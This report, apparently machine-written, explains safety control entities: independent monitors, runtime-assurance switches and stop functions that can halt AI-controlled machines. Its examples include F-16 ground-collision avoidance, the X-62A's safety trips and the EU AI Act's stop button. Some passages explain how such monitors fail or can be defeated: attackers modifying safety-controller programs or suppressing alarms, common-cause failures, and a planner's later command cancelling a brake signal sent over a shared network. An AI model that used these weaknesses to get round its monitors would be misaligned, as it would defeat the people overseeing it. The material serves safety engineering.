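# Safety control entities: independent means of halting an AI function or bringing its system to a safe state

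## What a safety control entity is

A safety control entity is a device, a program, a person or a second AI function that watches an AI function and can halt it, or bring the system it controls to a safe state, without relying on that function. Engineers also use other names for such entities, including safety monitor, shutdown system and emergency stop. A safety driver in a test car does the same job. The entity doesn't need to intervene while the AI function behaves safely.

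An AI function is the part of a system, usually machine-learned, whose outputs can lead to harm. Examples include the neural network that steers a vehicle and a language model with permission to run commands on a company's servers. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), from work for the US Navy's ordnance-safety office, proposes a working test for which functions need special treatment. A function qualifies if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample smaller than the full population of cases. They note that reviewers can read ordinary code and measure how much of it the tests exercise, but cannot review a trained network this way, and that trying every possible input would take too long even for small systems. They therefore recommend that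 anyone who wants an AI function to act autonomously first write down whether a human, or conventional hardware or software, could provide "checks and balances".

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, say more generally that an AI controlling a system with serious risks need not itself be safe. That seems right, but only to the extent that another part of the system catches the AI's dangerous outputs. That part, rather than the AI, must then be shown to be safe.

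### The older idea: one system to run the plant, another to shut it down

Refineries and chemical works have long used this arrangement. On a pressure vessel, for example, the plant's control system keeps the pressure near a target by continuously making small adjustments to flows. A separate safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, a controller and a valve or switch, exists to bring the process to a safe state. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) illustrates this with pressure sensors that feed a programmable safety controller, which operates a shutdown valve. Engineers call these three parts the input elements, the logic solver and the final elements.

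Plants keep the two systems separate because a fault in the control system is a common cause of rising pressure. If a single controller did both jobs, the same fault could raise the pressure and hold the shutdown valve open. Separation also lets engineers keep the shutdown logic small enough to test thoroughly and then leave unchanged, even though operators retune the control system whenever production changes.

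The vocabulary of this field carries over to AI with little change. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the base standard for electrical and electronic safety systems:

- Harm is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
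- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for the equipment in respect of a specific hazardous event.

The word "specific" in the last definition matters because no one can specify or test an entity that "makes the AI safe" in general. An engineer first has to name the event the entity protects against. The shutdown valve, for example, protects against overpressure but not against a leaking pipe.

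The ISO/IEC report covers non-AI safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. In this case, the AI function takes the place of the plant's control system, while the safety system stays in place.

A safety control entity is also rarely the first choice for reducing risk. ISO/IEC, following IEC 61508, put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives a longer list with the same logic. Designers should remove the hazard if they can, then change the design to reduce it, and only then add engineered features, which in general "actively interrupt the mishap sequence". Warning devices come next, and signs, procedures and training last. A safety control entity belongs among the engineered features. A warning light does not qualify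 by itself, because it interrupts nothing until somebody acts on it.

MITRE's *Safety Controller* (2023), an entry in a US non-profit's catalogue of attacks on industrial equipment, lists several real devices of this kind. Some bring a process to a safe state when it violates preset conditions. Emergency shutdown controllers return the plant to a static condition so that people can work on the problem. Burner management controllers run planned and unplanned shutdowns, but also handle start-up and supervise the flame. The same entry lists ways of attacking such controllers, including modifying their programs and suppressing their alarms, so putting safety functions in a separate device does not guarantee their independence.

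### A yard truck with two loops

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A driverless truck moves trailers around a freight yard at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h). A learned planner, a neural network trained on recordings of yard driving, steers the truck and sets its speed. People cross the yard on foot. A separate unit on the truck can apply the brakes but do nothing else.

Each of the two runs its own loop of sensing, deciding and acting, over and over, while the truck moves.

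| | Learned planner (the AI function) | Brake unit (the entity) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera images, position in the yard, speed | Distance to the nearest object ahead, speed |
| Deciding | Which path to take, and how fast | Whether the truck can still stop in the distance left |
| Acting | Steering, drive motor, ordinary braking | Applying the brakes |

The brake unit's task is easier than the planner's because it doesn't require evaluating the route or even using the truck's destination. The planner plays no part in the unit's decision and, if the design is sound, cannot override it.

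The hazard here is a heavy truck moving among people. The hazardous event is the truck continuing towards someone in its path, and the harm is the injury that may follow. The safe state is the truck stopped with its brakes on.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state in its main text as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the current mode and environment. For example, "weapons armed" is unsafe in storage but safe for everyone except the enemy when engaging a target. The guide's glossary has a stricter definition, under which a system in a safe state can do no harm to humans or other entities. Hardly any system meets that definition, since even a parked truck can block an ambulance. The first definition is the workable one, and under it, whether a state is safe depends on where the system is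 and what it is doing. The guide also says operators should treat the system as unsafe until they can verify a safe state. For the yard truck, operators would have to verify that the truck has stopped, not just that a braking command was sent.

A demand is an occasion on which the entity has to act. The brake unit faces a demand if the planner misclassifies a pedestrian's grey coat as tarmac and drives on, but not if the planner detects the pedestrian and slows in time. The unit can go wrong by failing to brake when there is a demand. It can also make a false trip, which is an intervention when there is no demand, such as braking hard for a plastic sheet that drifts across the yard.

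The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that the entity fails to act when it has to. It links the behaviour of the AI function to the danger that remains:

unhandled demands per year = demands per year × PFD

If the planner creates 20 demands a year and the brake unit has a PFD of 0.01, the yard would have on average 0.2 unhandled demands a year, or one every five years, compared with 20 a year without the unit. The formula counts dangerous occasions rather than injuries, because the pedestrian may jump aside.

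The PFD applies to the whole chain. If the sensor fails on 0.4% of demands, the logic on 0.1% and the brakes on 0.5%, and these failures are independent, the chain works with probability 0.996 × 0.999 × 0.995, or about 0.990. Its PFD is therefore about 0.01, close to the sum of the three figures. Better logic cannot bring the chain's PFD below the brakes' 0.5%. A unit that brakes too late has also failed on demand, because at 4 m/s the truck covers 0.4 m in every tenth of a second.

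The calculation requires the PFD for the demands that occur in operation, which may differ from those in the test programme. If fog impairs both the planner and the brake unit, demands will cluster when the unit is most likely to fail, and a PFD estimated from clear-weather trials will be too low. When one condition causes both to fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### Where the words come from

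The phrase "safety control entity" combines two expressions in MIL-STD-882E, which sorts software into categories by how much control it has over hazardous hardware. In the most demanding category, the software acts "without the possibility of predetermined safe detection and intervention by a control entity". The next category down allows time for detection and intervention "by independent safety mechanisms". A control entity can be a person or a thing with the authority to step in, but the wording does not require it to be independent. The second expression does require independence, but "mechanisms" suggests equipment and leaves out people.

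"Predetermined" also means that someone has to decide in advance what counts as danger and what the response will be. A safety argument therefore can't rely on a bystander who happens to be able to unplug the system.

The category definitions are older than the standard. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference briefing on the standard's software provisions, Smith (2012) traced the definitions to a joint-services software safety handbook of August 2010. He also named 2008 NATO guidance on munitions software as a basis for the whole section. The vocabulary is still in use. The current edition of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is Change 1 to the 2012 text. In a supplement for one of its test centres, the Air Force (2026) relabels the five software control categories A to E.

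The 2012 standard's mandatory definitions do not include "control entity". The 2021 guide from the Department of Defense partly fills this gap with a glossary entry that defines a control entity as a human or software that can control the system's functions on the authority of a "command entity", who is always a human. An "operator" is a human control entity.

This comes close to a safety control entity but leaves out plain hardware, such as a relay that cuts power when a wire breaks. It is also too broad, because in the guide a control entity may simply be whoever or whatever drives the vehicle, so the yard truck's learned planner could arguably qualify. The overseeing role appears more clearly under another of the guide's terms, the "deterministic checkpoint", a point at which the control entity may review the behaviour that the system's software has planned, and then intervene or withhold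 approval. The guide allows the reviewer to be anything from a person in the loop to a run-time monitoring program.

No published standard appears to define "safety control entity". In this report, it means any hardware, software or person that can independently detect unsafe behaviour by the AI function and either halt the function or bring its system to a safe state. The AI function's own good behaviour does not count, so a planner that usually brakes for pedestrians is a better planner but not its own safety control entity.

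### Three questions

The yard truck's brake unit is a separate box, but that is only weak evidence that it is independent of the planner. The unit may read the same distance sensor or draw on the same battery. If it contains a learned component, its makers may have trained that component on the same recordings. A fault in anything the two share could both make braking necessary and prevent the brake unit from responding.

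What makes it powerful enough? The unit has to detect the danger while there is still room to stop, and its command has to prevail over whatever the planner is doing with the drive motor. Stopping is also only one possible form of intervention. In a fault-tolerant design that Myklebust and colleagues adapt from the ISO/IEC report, a supervisory component compares an AI function's outputs with a safe domain. It can restrict those outputs, or switch control to a simpler backup. (The AI function in that design sits inside the safety system itself, a bolder use of AI than letting it run the plant.)

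The supervisory component in that design may be a human, a conventional program or another AI. In an extension of the design, from the same presentation, the supervisor should be a human, and the stated purpose is to gain trust in the application. That purpose concerns acceptance, which is separate from whether a person would notice the grey coat in time.

The answer also depends on the hazard. For the yard truck, a distance and a speed are nearly enough, and a very simple device can handle both. Nagy and Sivapragasam worked through a harder case, a fictional robot that carries a dangerous package and finds its recipient by image recognition. Handing the package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. To catch this mistake, an entity would have to tell one person from another, which is the task that led the designers to use a neural network.

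## How the entity detects that it must step in

The yard truck's brake unit needs little more than a distance and a speed to detect that it must step in. Other hazards show up in different measurements, so a trigger that works for one hazard may miss another. Whichever trigger the designers choose, the entity has to take the measurement itself, because a reading from the planner would include the planner's errors.

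### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a physical limit. The brake unit could act whenever the truck exceeds 5 m/s, using only its own speed sensor and a stored limit. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the UK's defence science laboratory, use the term "behaviour monitor" for a check that compares an AI function's inputs or outputs with known bounds. They point out that the right bound can change with the weather, since a safe speed on a dry road may be too fast in rain. They also warn that a tiny change in a learned component's input can make its output swing widely without crossing a bound, and that such a swing often indicates an error.

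An entity that only checks the present state against a limit can also step in too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. To step in early enough, the entity has to predict the breach. It must measure the car's position and speed and the distance to the wall, and it needs a model of how quickly the car can slow down.

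Some entities look for trouble earlier still, in what goes into the AI function. An input unlike the training data is "out of distribution", and a network's behaviour on it is hard to predict. Sometimes a cheap sensor is enough to detect this. A photocell, for instance, can establish that a drone is flying in light too poor for its camera. Subtler differences need a statistical measure, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe two:

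- **Learned confidence.** The network outputs a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the developers score it on the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the true answer, and add a penalty for low confidence. The network therefore scores best if c is low only where P is likely to be wrong. The result is not a probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing, and find it again whenever they change the model.
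- **Attribution-based confidence.** The monitor makes many slightly altered copies of an input, changing the most influential features most often, and runs the network on all of them. Confidence is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original. This works on any network without changes to it, but an unfamiliar input can produce a stable wrong answer. A grey coat that looks like tarmac from every angle would pass.

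Learned confidence comes from the AI function itself, and Bloomfield and colleagues think it is unlikely to be diverse enough to serve as the only monitor. A more basic problem is that this kind of trigger responds to unfamiliarity rather than danger. A network may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on a familiar one, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would make false trips and miss demands.

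A heartbeat is a signal that a component sends at fixed intervals while it is running. A missing heartbeat is much easier to detect, because the entity needs only its own clock. This check catches a planner that has crashed or frozen, but not one that is running normally and steering at a pedestrian. Designers often add reasonableness checks, which reject data outside a plausible range.

The right response to such a fault depends on the system. The truck's brake unit can stop the truck. An aircraft's safety system may instead have to avoid intervening, because an automatic recovery with a broken navigation unit could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

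The last trigger is a person's judgement, which can cover dangers that no rule covers, such as the delivery robot handing its package to the wrong recipient. The person still needs a separate source of information, because a supervisor who sees only the robot's label for the face in front of it cannot check whether the label is correct.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance uses these triggers to keep an untrusted controller within safe bounds while the system operates. Its basic form, the Simplex architecture, has four parts. The primary controller performs the system's task, and may be a neural network, a human or any software too complex to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the system and the primary controller's commands. A backup controller is designed only to keep the system safe. A switching rule determines which controller's command reaches the motors.

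In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out in their tutorial, the following happens many times a second:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor computes, from a model of the system, the state that the command would produce one step later.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could keep the system safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the command passes through unchanged. If not, the backup's command replaces it.

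The guarantee depends on step 3. Suppose the backup can keep the system safe starting from the current state. Either the proposed command leads to another state of that kind, or the backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. In both cases the system is recoverable one step later, and the same reasoning applies again. The argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain or replace it without verifying the safety mechanism again. The guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs too much from the model in step 2.

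It follows that the switching rule can't simply check whether anything is wrong yet. The tutorial distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no safety rule now, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system will never break one under a given controller. The car two feet from the wall is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. For straight-line motion towards an obstacle, the condition is

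v² ≤ 2ad

where v is the speed, a the deceleration the backup can achieve and d the distance left. If the yard truck can brake at 2 m/s² and is moving at 4 m/s, it is recoverable 5 m from a person (16 is less than 20) but not at 3 m (16 is more than 12), even before allowing for any delay in the brakes.

The safe set therefore depends on the backup as well as the situation. If rain halves the truck's braking to 1 m/s², the truck is no longer recoverable at 5 m, because 16 is more than 10, even though the planner has done nothing differently. A brake unit that still used the dry-weather figure would hand over too late for the backup to keep the truck safe.

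Engineers can write the truck's safe set as a formula, but this is often impractical for a complex machine such as an aircraft. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step, checking that the manoeuvre breaks no rule on the way and ends in a condition the system can hold indefinitely. A truck can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its manoeuvre might end in a safe circling path. Longer simulations cover more situations, but their predictions are more sensitive to noise.

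Deciding when to step in remains an active research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups existing rules for switching to a backup into three kinds: analytical approximations that engineers work out in advance, proofs that the system constructs as it runs, and fixed approximations of the safe region. The analytical rules take little computation, but they become overcautious when their mathematical certificates are restrictive. The paper concludes that a switching rule can be only as good as the description of the region from which the backup can recover.

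Designers also have to choose when the primary controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth at the boundary, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Designers can also replace the switch with a filter, which changes each command only as much as needed to keep the system in the safe set. Filters intervene more smoothly but generally need more computation.

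### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022 the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learned controllers fly it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's safety system monitors over 200 limits that keep it within a safe operating range. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

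Engineers had proven the system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft for machine learning. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called a trip "disconcerting" because things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. He also said that all of these flight tests were rated low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) describe trips that confine experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle, which gives the safety pilot space to recover if a test goes wrong. In their hypothetical test, a learned controller joins formation with a second aircraft. They assigned collision avoidance to a separate filter and treated the trips as a second, switching layer. The safety pilot would take over if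 other traffic came close.

This arrangement allowed the teams to change the learned controllers quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. An official on one of the two programmes said the safety trips let the team update its AI agents from flight data and fly them again within hours, without airworthiness problems. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the later dogfighting work involved over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In these fights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph.

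The flights are good evidence that a fixed safety layer can make frequent changes to an AI function acceptable. They are weaker evidence about how well the trips work alone, because a pilot was always aboard too. *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (The Aviationist, 2026) reports that in early 2026 test pilots still flew aboard to disengage the AI agent if necessary.

### A 2026 flight test of a blended monitor

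*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a less abrupt form of runtime assurance on the same jet. The system, Guardrails, continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. It then takes the smaller of two margins: the closest the aircraft would come to a limit during the manoeuvre, and how far inside a known safe region it would finish.

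As this margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes the backup's command into the pilot's. The mixing value ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does. The tests covered limits on g-forces (the loads from hard turns and pull-ups), maximum and minimum altitudes, the boundary of a permitted area, and combinations of these.

The team ran 14 test scenarios over five flights, some with a pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the limits in all of them. The deliberate attempts make this a harder test than routine flying, but the sample is small. If each scenario counts as one independent demand, 14 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) as high as 0.19.

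The pilot was also human. Guardrails doesn't depend on who or what produces a command, so the method should carry over to learned controllers. But a learned controller may produce sequences of commands that no test pilot would think to try, and these flights didn't include any.

### Acting as late as possible: the F-16's ground-collision system

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The usual causes are disorientation and loss of consciousness from high g-forces. The F-16 already had six warning systems to prevent such crashes, but the Air Force's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and warnings often came so early that conscious pilots ignored them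 or switched the systems off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, takes control instead. It finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and uses a digital map to build a profile of the highest terrain ahead. It also constantly calculates the path of a recovery, in which the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g. If that path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain profile, the system flies the recovery and then returns control.

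This is the predictive trigger from the Simplex architecture, with a human as the untrusted controller. Earlier systems used altitude as the trigger, which works poorly because a jet in a steep, fast dive needs far more height to recover than one in a shallow descent.

The designers of Auto GCAS had to decide how late it should step in. They measured this by the "time available", which is the time left until a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at many angles and speeds and began a recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold. The results gave a design criterion of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than this is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Auto GCAS typically acts even later, with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

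Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial opens with a case from May 2016, in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. The warning system and the instructor had both detected the danger, but only Auto GCAS could fly the student's jet, and it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

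Preventing collisions ranked last among Auto GCAS's requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Each exclusion prevents harmful or unwanted interventions, but also means the system will not act in some cases where a recovery is needed.

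The designers of Auto GCAS aimed to prevent 98% of the crashes in the historical record, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.02 if future demands resemble past ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, also undated, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Either count is a strong reason to fit the system, but to confirm the 98%, investigators would also need the number of crashes that Auto GCAS should have prevented and didn't.

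### Missed demands and false trips

Any trigger based on an uncertain measurement needs a threshold, and moving the threshold to reduce missed interventions increases false ones, and vice versa. Suppose something comes near the yard truck's path 100,000 times a year. As in the earlier example, 20 of these encounters are demands, where the planner would drive into a person. The other 99,980 are harmless. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is general.

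| Brake unit's setting | PFD | False trips per harmless encounter | Missed demands a year | False trips a year | Share of trips that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.001 | 1% | 0.02 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Middle | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 100 | 17% |
| Tolerant | 0.1 | 0.01% | 2 | 10 | 64% |

At the middle setting, the brake unit responds correctly in about 99.9% of encounters, yet five out of six of its stops are false. Harmless encounters outnumber demands by about 5,000 to 1, so even a small error rate among them causes more stops than the demands do. For half of the stops to be genuine, the unit could trip on only about 1 in 5,000 harmless encounters. In general, the false-trip rate has to be about as low as the proportion of encounters that involve a real hazard.

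Improving an AI function can make its safety control entity look worse. If the developers improve the planner until it creates only 2 demands a year, the middle setting still gives 100 false trips, and the genuine share falls from 17% to 2%. The yard is safer, but the staff now see about fifty unnecessary stops for every useful one.

They may then switch the unit off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, who trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. One pilot in an earlier study thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. If the yard staff disabled the middle setting for a tenth of the year, the original planner would cause about 2.2 missed demands instead of 0.2, which is slightly worse than running the tolerant setting all year.

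The best threshold therefore depends on the consequences of a false trip and on who bears them. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial contrasts Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly without much harm but must not close on a person. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which results in fewer unwanted recoveries but less protection.

To reduce both errors at once, designers need a better measurement. Replacing altitude with time available reduced both on the F-16, because time available distinguishes a deliberate low pass from a dive the pilot will not survive. The F-22 programme kept the automatic recovery but, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, triggered it at a preset altitude. That was easier to integrate, but a single altitude can't suit both a shallow descent and a steep dive.

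## The power to stop a machine

A safety control entity needs the power to act on what it detects. It has enough power if its command stops the machine whatever the AI function is doing at the time. In the F-16 incident of May 2016, neither the cockpit warning nor the instructor on the radio had this power, because neither could move the controls.

### What a stop function needs

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, give a checklist for this. It applies to AI applications that could injure people or cause very high financial damage if they malfunction. Each needs a stop function that:

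- takes priority over everything else the application does
- shuts down all threats from the parts under its control
- offers a way to control threats that the application gives rise to
- stays active until somebody resets it
- resets only after explicit confirmation.

Developers who let only certain people use the stop have to justify this in detail. They also have to test the safety functions on the installed system before it goes into operation.

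The list omits the route that the command takes to the actuators (the motors, brakes and valves that produce movement). This route must also be one that the AI function cannot block, because even a stop command with top priority in the application's software will not arrive if that software has frozen.

The catalogue's German original dates from 2021, and its list draws on clause 5.5 of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) replaced that edition. In the new edition, clause 5.4 covers emergency, protective and normal stops, and a separate clause, 5.5.2, covers resetting and the interlock that prevents a restart. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) counts this interlock among the safety functions that the 2011 edition did not list. Preventing a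 restart is thus now a separate safety function as well as a property of the emergency stop.

ISO 10218-2, the companion standard for complete robot installations, also keeps the requirement that an emergency stop end all hazardous machine functions, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers automatically, must end the hazardous functions that the device is meant to control. On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards, so manufacturers who follow them can presume they meet the corresponding requirements of EU machinery law.

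The same standard grades the reliability of each stop on a scale from a to e, where e is the highest. By default, an emergency stop needs only level c, but a protective stop needs level d. People use the emergency stop when everything else has failed, but it works only if somebody notices the danger and presses the button in time. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, therefore rules out using it "as a substitute for safeguarding measures", as *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems continuously compliant, points out. The button can stop the machine but cannot detect danger, so the safety control entity consists of both the button and the person watching the machine.

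### Stopping by command and running by permission

An entity can stop a machine by command, sending a stop signal only when it detects danger. Alternatively, the machine can run by permission, in which case the entity keeps sending an all-clear signal and the machine halts whenever the signal stops.

The two designs differ most when the entity itself fails. Under the command design, a working entity sends nothing between demands, so a failure can go unnoticed until the next one. Suppose the yard truck's brake unit fails silently once every ten years on average, and staff discover this only at a yearly test. Each failure then lasts half a year on average, so the unit is out of action 5% of the time, which alone gives a PFD of 0.05. Monthly tests would reduce the PFD to about 0.004.

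Under the permission design, the same breakdown stops the truck at once, so the yard gets a false trip instead of a missed demand, and the staff find out immediately. The principle also works without software. In a spring-applied brake, a spring pushes the brake on and an electric current holds it off, so a cut wire or a flat battery applies the brake.

Permission can still fail dangerously if it gets stuck on. An electrical contact may weld shut, or a crashed program may go on repeating its last all-clear. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe remedies for both:

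- **Two monitored contactors.** A contactor is a heavy-duty switch that closes only while current flows through its coil. An emergency-stop design from Siemens, where the paper's authors work, uses two of them to cut the power and checks that both respond. Calculations from component data give the pair a dangerous failure rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- **Messages that expire.** PROFIsafe, a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary networks, gives each message a sequence number, a checksum and a time limit. An old message that a crashed program repeats has the wrong number, so the receiver doesn't accept it as a new all-clear.

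Ding and colleagues used PROFIsafe over a wireless link to stop a humanoid robot that moved small cubes between two workstations. The robot was meant to stand still if messages from the safety controller stopped. The team broke the connection in four ways, including stopping the safety controller itself, and tested each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a stable standing stop in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

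This is direct evidence that running by permission can cope with a dead entity, though with 12 successes, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.22 (at 95% confidence). The design also has a weak point, because the software that detected the missing messages ran on the robot's own computer, alongside the software that kept the robot balanced. That computer has no safety rating, and if it froze, nothing would detect that permission had lapsed. The protection therefore depends on having something outside the AI function check for permission.

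Designers also have to choose how long the machine waits for a late message. The humanoid's messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds to arrive, and the time limit was at most 192 milliseconds. With a shorter limit, the robot would stop sooner after a real failure, but brief wireless dropouts would cause more unnecessary stops. The team left the effect of lost messages to a later study.

Withdrawing permission to run works for machines that are safe when halted. An aircraft in flight cannot safely halt, which is one reason the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system commands a recovery maneuver instead.

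### The three stop categories

Withdrawing an AI system's authority does not determine how the machine stops. *ARC-2* criticises governance proposals for treating this withdrawal and a physical stop as the same thing, and leaves open whether the withdrawal needs its own reliability grade. For the physical stop, engineers use the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

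A single product can use all three. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), which reports collision experiments with industrial robots, lists which events trigger which stop on the UR10e, a robot arm made by Universal Robots. The yard-truck column is invented.

| Category | Sequence | UR10e arm | Yard truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the actuators immediately | Limit violation or detected fault | Cut the drive motor's supply at once |
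| 1 | Slow down under control, then cut power | Emergency stop button | Brake to a halt, then cut the supply |
| 2 | Stop under control and leave the power on | Safeguard stop, for example from a light curtain | Brake to a halt with the motor still live |

A category 0 stop relies least on the machine's controller, because opening a switch is enough to cut the power. But cutting the power doesn't by itself slow the machine. If rolling resistance slows the truck at 0.1 m/s², it will coast for 80 m from 4 m/s, compared with 4 m if it brakes at 2 m/s². A category 0 stop would suit the truck only if springs applied the brakes when the power was cut.

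A Category 1 stop is shorter and smoother, but it relies on the controller working during the slowdown. Designers can limit this reliance with a separate timer that cuts the power whether or not the machine has finished slowing down.

A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, which makes restarting easy but also means the machine can move again by mistake. The safety system on Universal Robots' arms therefore monitors whether the arm stays still. The owner can set the arm to resume work automatically or only after a manual reset. Restarting requires explicit confirmation after an emergency stop, but not after every protective stop.

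Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes an exception where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine has a monitored standstill. The survey also stresses that a category applies only if the power and the motion actually follow the required sequence. A program that only sets the target speed to zero has not made a category 0 stop, even if its developers call it one. Even a real category 0 stop may cause harm if a legged robot is in mid-stride, because the robot would fall over.

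The 2025 robot standards also require a normal stop, for occasions such as the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, one purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The duty to design systems this way falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop them or put them on the market, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*.

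The Article therefore gives the power to stop the system to specific people chosen by the organisation using it. An automatic brake unit alone would not satisfy the Article, and a bystander endangered by the system gains no right to stop it.

The wording leaves most of the engineering open. It sets no stop category or time limit, and does not require the system to stay stopped until somebody resets it. It also does not specify the path the stop command must take, so a button that sends a request to the AI system's own software would arguably comply, provided the software acts on it. The duty applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so providers can argue that a particular system needs less.

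A "safe state" is especially hard to define for systems that do not physically move anything. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment software that reads CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. Halting it prevents further scoring but does not help applicants it has already ranked too low for a recruiter to see. Halting a software agent would also require revoking its access to other systems.

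These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed the duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

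### A brake command on the planner's network

Suppose the yard truck's builders save a cable by sending the brake unit's stop command over the network that the planner already uses for steering, drive and ordinary braking. ISO 10218-1 would not apply to the truck, since Hartmann and colleagues list applications with mobile platforms among its exclusions, and driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. But engineers can still use the ISO 10218-1 criteria to test the design.

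Priority between commands is the easiest part to get wrong. The brake controller may receive "brake fully" from the brake unit and, 20 milliseconds later, "no braking" from the planner. If it acts on the latest message, the planner cancels the stop. The controller has to rank commands by sender, and the planner must not be able to change the ranking.

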